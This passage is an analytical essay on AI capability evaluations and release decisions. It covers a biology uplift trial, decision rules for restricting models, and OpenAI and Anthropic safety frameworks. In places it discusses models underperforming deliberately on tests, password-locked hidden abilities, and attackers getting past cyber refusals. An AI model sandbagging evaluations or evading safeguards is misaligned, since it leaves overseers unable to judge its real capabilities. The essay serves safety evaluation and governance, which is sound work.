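- The five tasks must be like a random sample from the tasks that matter. To predict the effect on a new task, the model draws a new g from the distribution fitted to the old ones, and five tasks say little about how widely that distribution spreads. The prior therefore has some influence on the interval.
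- AI must shift the log-odds by the same amount for everyone who attempts a task. The model allows for differences in skill, but not for people who get more out of AI than others do.
- Failure must mean the same thing on each task. Participants could not attempt the virus task until they had succeeded at growing cells, so some of the recorded failures are tasks that people never got to try.

Cross-validation provides little evidence about the first assumption. The pooled model scored a negligible 1.8 points better than one that estimated each task's effect separately.

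The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. If AI multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, a 5% success rate rises to 7.3%, a ratio of 1.46, while a 78% success rate rises to 84%, a ratio of 1.08. A ratio of 1.42 for a typical task therefore doesn't carry over to an easy one.

To judge danger from this estimate, an analyst would need to know four things the trial leaves unidentified: how gains on single tasks combine over a longer sequence of tasks, how much AI helps skilled people, how well the participants elicited the models' capabilities, and what newer models would do.

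### How gains combine over a sequence

Suppose that an attack requires five steps, and that half of all people succeed at each step without AI and 70% succeed with it, so AI multiplies the success rate at each step by 1.4. If the gains multiply, the chance of completing all five steps rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. But the same figures are also compatible with a gain of only 1.4 for the whole sequence, if the people who succeed at one step are the same people who succeed at all the others.

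| How success at the steps is related | All five steps without AI | All five steps with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| One step is the bottleneck, and whoever passes it passes the rest | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |

The chance of completing a sequence of steps is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second among people who passed the first, and so on. Success rates for single steps cover everyone, including people who failed earlier steps. The two kinds of rate are equal only if passing one step is unrelated to a person's chances at the next, so an analyst who multiplies the single-step gains assumes independence.

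Values outside the range from 1.4 to 5.4 are also possible. If success at each step were independent with AI but depended on a single bottleneck without it, AI would cut the completion rate from 50% to 16.8% even while improving every step. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but the AI group in the trial did better on two of the three core tasks and worse at completing all three, although that gap was only one person and could easily be due to chance.

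The trial's records allow a rough check of whether success at one core task was independent of success at the others. Everyone who succeeded at producing the virus had already succeeded at growing cells. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at these two tasks, about 2.2% of the internet group (12% of 18%) would have completed all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, three times as high, presumably because capable people tend to succeed at several tasks. Steps outside the trial can't be checked this way, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

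When planning the trial, the team assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus. They predicted completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a 2.1-fold increase. With the same success rates for single tasks but no correlation, they would have predicted 13.0% and 31.2%, a 2.4-fold increase.

The gain on each task is also limited, because no probability exceeds 1. In the internet group, 78% succeeded at measuring liquids, so the gain on that task can be at most 1 / 0.78, or about 1.3. With this limit on one task and gains of 1.4 on the other four, the combined gain falls from 5.4 to 4.9. If people already succeeded 80% of the time at each of five independent steps, perfect help could multiply the rate of completing all five by at most 1 / 0.8⁵, or about 3.1.

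The limit matters more for individuals than for averages. A person with a 90% chance at each of three tasks will complete all three 73% of the time, so no help could raise that by a factor of more than 1.4. If most people who finish a sequence are like this, AI can't do much to raise the chances of those most likely to finish, even when it clearly helps the average person on the average task. This may partly explain why the Bayesian model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35), when 1.42 cubed is 2.9. The comparison is rough because 1.42 describes a hypothetical new task, not the average of the three core tasks.

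### People with more skill

Suppose AI raises the completion rate by 2 percentage points for novices and 20 for trained biologists. A trial with only novices would find an effect of 2 points, but the average effect in a population split evenly between novices and trained biologists would be 11. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) calls the first the sample average effect and the second the target average effect. When a trial includes both groups, an analyst can estimate the effect for each and weight the two by their shares of the target population.

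Reweighting a trial's data to estimate the effect on other people works only if the participants are exchangeable with people outside the trial. In *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019), that means participants can stand in for nonparticipants with the same recorded characteristics. The trial must also include some people of each kind the estimate is meant to cover. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so reweighting their data can't give the effect on a trained biologist.

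They did test whether the effect on growing cells varied with prior experience, and found no significant variation. But each standard deviation of extra experience could still multiply the odds ratio for AI by anything from 0.34 to 1.36. A biologist who scored 25 out of 30 on the team's experience survey would be more than four standard deviations above the average participant. Over four standard deviations, the range widens to about 0.01 to 3.4, assuming the same multiplier applies at each step, which nobody has checked.

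AI might help skilled people more than novices, because they can recognise bad advice and ask sharper questions. It might also help them less, because they succeed more often without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, says only that the size of the effect may depend on the user's expertise. An analyst can still calculate a tipping point. In the trial, novices' completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, so for AI to raise experts' rate by 15 points, its effect on them would have to exceed the estimate for novices by about 16 points.

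### How well the participants used the models

The elicited fraction has a counterpart in these trials, because a participant can fail to draw out everything a model can do. Participants in the AI group had four hours of training, and their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

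People who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells. This doesn't rule out a benefit from better use, because the amount of use wasn't randomized. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 0.71 to 2.73 per standard deviation of use. A future trial could largely settle whether better use helps by giving randomly chosen participants much more training.

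One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says that such trials measure a combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Both points suggest that the trial understated what AI could do for a determined person, while the fully equipped laboratory and the missing safety filters suggest that it overstated this. The author concludes that we don't yet know whether these trials overstate or understate real effects.

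### Newer models

The trial doesn't identify the effect of any particular model, because participants could switch between companies' models and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. All of those models are now old, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the evidence about newer models is indirect.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. But strong results on written problems had also raised expectations for the laboratory trial. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Trial participants with access to o3 still completed the core tasks no more often than the internet group.

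In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examining the planning stage of the DNA task, which requires no manual skill. The original records showed that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate in the lab work itself may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), and the models' mistakes explain part of the disappointing result. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

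The trial does not show whether a newer model would have doubled the success rate. Thirty-one of the 77 participants had requested materials but not used a workable plan. If correct advice had brought them up to the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded, or 32%. If they were also less able at the bench, the total might have stayed at 12, or 16%. If all 31 had succeeded, the rate would have been 56%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how these people would have done with a correct plan. A comparison with the internet group would also need to account for how many of its members failed at the same stage.

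### Fixed values and a prior for the next trial

Forecasts collected around the trial can show how this unknown affects a risk estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage. Respondents answered again for several hypothetical results of a repeat trial with 2026 models.

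| Share of the AI group completing the core tasks | Median forecast of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is a sensitivity analysis with three fixed values. Suppose a government would act if the risk exceeded 0.5%. A straight line between the first two rows reaches that risk at a completion rate of 15%. The analysis cannot determine whether the newer models are above or below that rate.

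A prior over the three rows can determine whether the government acts. The median forecast for a 2026 repeat of the trial was a completion rate of 7%. One prior with roughly that average puts a probability of 92% on the first row, 6% on the second and 2% on the third. The average risk is then 0.34%, so the government would not act. With equal weight on the three rows, the average risk is 0.77%, so it would act. The trial with mid-2025 models doesn't directly support either set of weights, because it contains no information about how much the models have improved since.

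The forecasters' record is a reason to be cautious about the first prior. Their median prediction for the AI group in 2025 was 27%, and the result was 5%. If their 2026 forecast is 22 points too low, as the earlier one was 22 points too high, the 2026 figure would be 29% and the risk about 0.8%. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, but the forecasters had seen the same trial and one another's answers, so their agreement is little guide to how far they might all be wrong.

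A repeat trial would replace the prior for the completion rate with data. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and proposes running such trials about twice a year. Estimating the risk of an outbreak from the completion rate would still require judgement, because no trial with harmless materials can show which estimates are right. Before the forecasters saw the result, the middle half of their estimates of that risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

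## Deciding about a dangerous capability when the estimate rests on an assumption

A developer has to decide whether to release or restrict a model before anyone has measured everything relevant to the danger. Restricting a model here means applying the safeguards that the developer's framework requires above the capability threshold. The decision depends on the evidence and on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and different rules for combining the two can lead to opposite decisions from the same 60 successes.

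### Expected loss

Suppose that missing a danger costs three times as much as restricting a harmless model, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Let q be the probability that the ceiling exceeds the threshold of 0.50. In units of the cost of a needless restriction, the expected loss is 3q from release and 1 − q from restriction. The two are equal when q is 0.25, so a developer who wants the smallest expected loss restricts the model whenever q is higher. In general, the cut-off is

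1 / (1 + r),

where r is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless restriction. Three of the flat priors for the running example put q at 0.20, 0.43 and 0.71.

| Prior | q | Expected loss from release | Expected loss from restriction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited fraction uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Release |
| Elicited fraction uniform from 0.3 to 1 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 0.57 | Restrict |
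| Ceiling uniform from 0.3 to 1 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.29 | Restrict |

If the prior for the elicited fraction is uniform, the decision changes when the lower end of the prior drops below about 0.47. The test provides no evidence about whether the fraction could be between 0.3 and 0.47, so two developers with identical results could defend opposite decisions.

The costs can matter as much as the prior. All three priors favour restriction if r is above 4, and all three favour release if r is below 0.4. For the harms that safety frameworks address, r could be very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But crossing a threshold only makes such harm more likely. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards adds a one-in-a-thousand chance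 of a $200 billion disaster, an expected cost of $200 million. If a needless restriction would cost $2 million, r is 100 and the cut-off is about 1%, so the developer should restrict the model under any of the three priors. If it would cost $200 million, the cut-off is 50%, and the developer should restrict the model only under the prior that gives 0.71. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess that no capability test can check.

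The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer may bear all the losses from a restriction but only a tenth of the losses from a disaster. Its r is then 0.3 instead of 3, and its cut-off rises to 0.77, so it would release the model under all three priors. A regulator who counted everyone's losses would restrict it under two of them. The developer should therefore publish the losses it assumed, because outsiders may disagree with those even if they accept its prior.

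### Worst case and regret

A developer without a defensible prior can use the minimax rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With no assumption about elicitation, the ceiling may be anywhere from 0.30 to 1. The worst-case loss is then 3 for release and 1 for restriction, so the rule requires restriction. If the elicited fraction is at least 0.75, the ceiling is at most 0.40. Release then causes no loss and restriction causes a loss of 1, so the rule permits release.

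Sampling uncertainty can reverse this second answer. The interval around the range ended at 0.48, just below the threshold, when the 200 attempts were independent. If they were instead five attempts at each of 40 tasks, the interval could end at about 0.59, and a cautious developer would restrict the model.

Minimax regret is a similar rule that considers only avoidable losses. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available option would have produced in the same situation. The developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the running example, the correct option in each situation has zero loss, so regret equals loss and both rules lead to the same choice.

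The minimax and minimax regret rules can disagree when safeguards are weak. Suppose that safeguards prevent only a fifth of the harm from a dangerous model, so restricting it still leaves a loss of 2.4. The worst loss is 2.4 from restriction and 3 from release, so the minimax rule still requires restriction. But releasing a dangerous model adds only 0.6 to the loss, whereas restricting a safe one adds 1, so minimax regret permits release. Regret seems the better guide here, because most of the harm would occur whatever the developer did. For the same reason, the cut-off under the expected-loss rule rises from 0.25 to about 0.63.

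The developer may also be able to restrict access for only some users. If safeguards that work fully apply to a share s of users, the largest regret is s if the model is harmless and 3(1 − s) if it is dangerous. These are equal when s is 0.75, which limits the regret to 0.75 instead of 1. This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the share of users with full access. If one attacker could do all the damage, who gets full access matters much more than how many people do.

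### When no test result could change the decision

Critics of worst-case rules can point out that using the full range leads the developer to restrict the model whatever the test result. A model that failed all 200 attempts might still have a ceiling above 0.50, and a score above 0.50 would show the danger directly, so the test would be a waste of money. Minimax regret has the same problem, because both mistakes remain possible at any score below the threshold.

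The objection is correct about the full range. Test results start to matter again if the developer adopts a floor for the elicited fraction. The ceiling is then at most the score divided by the floor, so the rule permits release if

score < threshold × floor.

With a threshold of 0.50, the score must be below 0.375 if the floor is 0.75, and below 0.25 if the floor is 0.5. The gap between the cut-off and the threshold is a safety margin, which should also cover sampling uncertainty. With a floor of 0.75 and 200 independent attempts, the upper end of the interval stays below 0.375 only if the model succeeds at most 62 times, so the 60 successes just pass.

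Most of the dispute then concerns the floor, and some past shortfalls were very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes tests in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. It succeeded on 5% at first. A new scaffold from a project called Naptime raised this to 71% with one attempt at each flaw and to 100% with several. The elicited fraction in the first test was therefore at most 0.07 for single attempts. A developer with a floor of 0.5 would have cleared the model, since 5% is far below 25%.

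Several small shortfalls can also combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor consider nine features of a test, such as its prompts, tools and reasoning mode. If each preserves 95% of a model's performance and their effects are independent, the test elicits 63% of what the model can do. If each preserves 90%, it elicits 39%. The running example's tipping point of 0.6 lies between these figures. They caution that the features interact and can compensate for one another, so these percentages are illustrations, not estimates.

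### The value of further elicitation

A developer can often postpone the decision and collect more evidence. The value of that evidence, before subtracting the cost of collecting it, is how much it would lower the expected loss. Knowing the ceiling exactly would make every decision correct, so it would be worth the entire current expected loss. But unlimited attempts with the same set-up would reveal only the long-run success rate.

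The table also includes a second elicitation team, which has an 80% chance of demonstrating a success rate above 0.50 if the ceiling is above 0.50, and no chance otherwise. All savings are in units of the loss from a needless restriction.

| Present value of q | Best decision now | Saving from unlimited attempts | Saving from the second team | Saving from knowing the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
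| 0.20 | Release | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.43 | Restrict | less than 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.71 | Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

More attempts have some value if q is 0.20, because a long-run success rate above about 0.31 would push q past the cut-off and lead to restriction. If q is 0.43, the success rate would have to be below 0.24 to justify release, which the 200 attempts make very unlikely. With the prior that gives 0.71, no success rate would justify release. (The savings from unlimited attempts allow for the sampling uncertainty that remains after 200 attempts. The other savings leave it out.)

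If the second team fails to demonstrate the danger, q falls from 0.20 to 0.05, from 0.43 to 0.13, or from 0.71 to 0.33. Because 0.33 is still above 0.25, a developer who starts at 0.71 would restrict the model whatever the team reported. That developer should pay for a search only if the team would find the danger, when it exists, more than about 87% of the time.

The team's 80% success rate is itself an assumption. The team's record on password-locked models could support it, but only for abilities that researchers hid on purpose. Even so, an evaluator can defend a claim about a search method with evidence from many models.

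Companies already face this choice between acting and learning more. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model seems able to remove a bottleneck to an attack, developers may add precautionary safeguards or assess the model further, for example with a threat simulation. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend "deep dive" research. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Further research is most valuable when a plausible result would change the decision, and the group could ask for that result to be named in advance.

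### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. To test for these, OpenAI uses the strongest available settings and scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. It still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty, but the framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" and gives no formula.

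The framework is more specific about models that underperform deliberately. Evaluators must either overcome the underperformance or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have scored. A low score alone does not provide such a bound, so they would also need something like a lower bound on the elicited fraction.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a web browser and a computer terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company treated the model as High for biological and chemical risks. The threshold was that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" of this. OpenAI used the same wording for gpt-5-thinking. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply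 irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous.

This is an expected-loss argument with a low threshold. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review, and OpenAI could still sell the product, so the loss from a needless restriction was fairly small. The later trial with 153 novices doesn't show that the precaution was needless, because the trial's result was compatible with a sizeable benefit to novices.

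The decision about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 was more expensive. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

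Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, since a model's failure on tests cannot by itself rule out a hidden ability. Yet OpenAI had assessed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, so the phrase must mean that the probability had become too high to ignore. Readers would need to know the cut-off to check that judgement.

The response was also less drastic than the one the framework prescribes for a confirmed Critical model. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model. A partial pause is reasonable when a model might be Critical but this has not been confirmed, but it would be easier to assess if the framework had described it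 beforehand.

By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed it did. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 recently disclosed ones. During that testing, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

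The September finding required a judgement that success against a browser and an operating system shows an ability to attack "many" such systems. It needed no assumption about the elicited fraction, because better elicitation could only have strengthened it.

After a positive finding, the release decision depends on the safeguards, and estimates of their strength also rest on an assumption. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More skilled attackers might get through more often, so the figure may overstate the protection, just as a low capability score may understate the danger. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, which reduces its reliance on the refusal rate.

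### Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

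A developer needs only to think that a dangerous capability is probable enough to justify the safeguards to treat a model as having it, but judging that the model lacks the capability requires assuming that the tests would have revealed it.

An outside review by MCNAIR shows how much depends on that second assumption. It describes a model at the CB-2 threshold as one that would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. The review found that Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not meet this threshold rested mostly on red-teaming, in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These failures are evidence that the model is below the threshold only if the red team was about as good at using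 it as a real attacker would be. The evidence would also be weaker if the attacker could supply the missing judgement.

Some of Anthropic's other findings rely on comparisons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because the model scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Like any relative assessment, this assumes that the tests did not elicit a much smaller share of Claude Sonnet 5's ability than of Mythos 5's. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. It had treated both models as CB-1 and not CB-2.

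Anthropic has sometimes changed its response because it was uncertain. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, it also introduced protective measures for CB-2 risks even though it had judged that its models fell short of the CB-2 threshold.

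That post proposes intermediate warning levels that partial evidence would trigger, with the response to each decided before anyone sees the results. In the running example, a developer could require extra monitoring at a score of 0.25 and full safeguards at 0.375. Setting the levels in advance would make it harder to explain away an inconvenient score, and a mistake at the lower level would have milder consequences. The developer would still need a reason for choosing 0.25, and that reason would again be an assumption about the elicited fraction.

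### Rules that require justified assumptions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their legal duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and explains that developers compare their risk estimates with acceptance criteria they have chosen beforehand. OpenAI's governance framework (2026) applies the company's own approach to the code's requirements. When applying acceptance criteria, a developer could allow for weak elicitation with a safety margin like the one in the running example.

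The code also says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Read strictly, this exception would rarely cover a simple capability test, because a low score with a simple scaffold cannot conclusively rule out that the model would do much better with a different one. Other evidence might, such as proof that the model is too small to do the task under any set-up.

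Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a stricter rule. Developers would publish a list of the assumptions behind their evaluations and a justification for each one, and outside experts would review both. Regulators could halt development if a model was too dangerous or if the justifications were inadequate. A claim that an existing model is safe rests on three main assumptions:

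- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

For future models, Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions, including that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability and early enough for someone to act. They think developers might be able to justify the elicitation assumption for misuse by outsiders, because evaluators can fine-tune the model and remove its safety training, while the public has only monitored access. This advantage disappears if attackers steal the weights. They see no clear way at present to justify the assumption for harm that a model causes on its own.

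One proposal is to halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with "very high probability". How high that should be depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless restriction. In the running example, suppose the developer assumes an elicited fraction of 0.75 and thinks there is a 0.43 probability of danger if this assumption is wrong. If a missed danger is three times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer needs to be only 42% sure of the assumption to release the model. If it is 99 times as bad, the developer needs to be about 98% sure. So requiring very high probability makes sense for catastrophic harms but would be excessive for mild ones.

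Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. A regulator who applied the proposal strictly would therefore halt development of the most advanced systems whatever their test scores, so the objection to worst-case rules applies here too. They reply that evaluations are still worth running because they reveal dangers, but that nobody should use them as proof of safety without the justifications. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions is the easier part of the proposal to defend, because it takes little effort and lets a regulator match the standard of justification to the potential harm.

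Barnett and Thiergart also argue in their other paper that scores are lower bounds on capability. Safeguards must protect against at least what a model has demonstrated and should go further, but we can't tell from the score how much further. A developer who publishes "at least 0.30" has described the test honestly but has not yet given a reason to release the model.

### What academic papers disclose

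Readers can judge an assumption about elicitation only if they know how the evaluators ran the test. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and found 18,574 that evaluated named models. Of the roughly 4,800 whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Among papers on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts stated the reasoning mode, a lower rate than in the full texts.

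The models were also often out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Yet they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general. Among the 746 papers that stated their testing date and used a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the 10.45-point figure may depend partly on the testing dates they had to estimate.

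The team could not afford human coders for the whole collection, so a language model extracted most of this information, with checks against other models. The audit also did not cover evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which may be better documented. An earlier audit that it cites found that 96.9% of medical papers in leading journals named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Authors apparently leave out much of what a reader would need to judge the elicited fraction, even when they name the model version.

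Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the model version, testing date, tools and prompting strategy. These details would let another team repeat a test and try to improve on it. A report that supports a release decision also needs to state what its authors assumed about methods they did not try.

### What a report should contain

The table shows how a developer could report the running example. Some entries could help an attacker, and Barnett and Thiergart would publish the assumptions only where doing so is safe. Outside reviewers should still see the full version. The last entry matters because a developer may be able to block findings, as OpenAI could when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

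| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Class of elicitation effort | Three engineers with one month, a fixed computing budget and paid access, using tools available on a stated date |
| Test conditions | Model version, prompts, scaffold, tools, reasoning mode, sampling settings, token budget and rules for ending an attempt |
| Score, as a lower bound | 60 successes in 200 attempts, or 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.36; the number of separate tasks |
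| Doubtful attempts | How many involved cheating, refusals or broken tools, and the score under each reasonable way of counting them |
| Unidentified quantity | The elicited fraction, assumed to be at least 0.75 |
| Reason for the assumption | The team's results on locked models, and later improvements on the scores of earlier models |
| Tipping point | An elicited fraction of 0.6, or about 0.73 with sampling uncertainty |
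| Results under other assumptions | A ceiling of 0.30 to 0.60 if the floor is 0.5, and 0.30 to 1 with no floor; a probability of danger of 0.20, 0.43 or 0.71 under three stated priors |
| Link to real harm | Why success on these tasks would help the people in the threat scenario, and which steps the test left out |
| Decision rule | Release if the highest ceiling allowed by the assumed floor, including sampling uncertainty, is below 0.50; the assumed cost of each mistake |
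| Evidence that would reverse the decision | Any result within the stated class that shows an elicited fraction below 0.73; the date of the next test |
| Independence | Who reviewed the assumptions, and who had the power to change or block the report |
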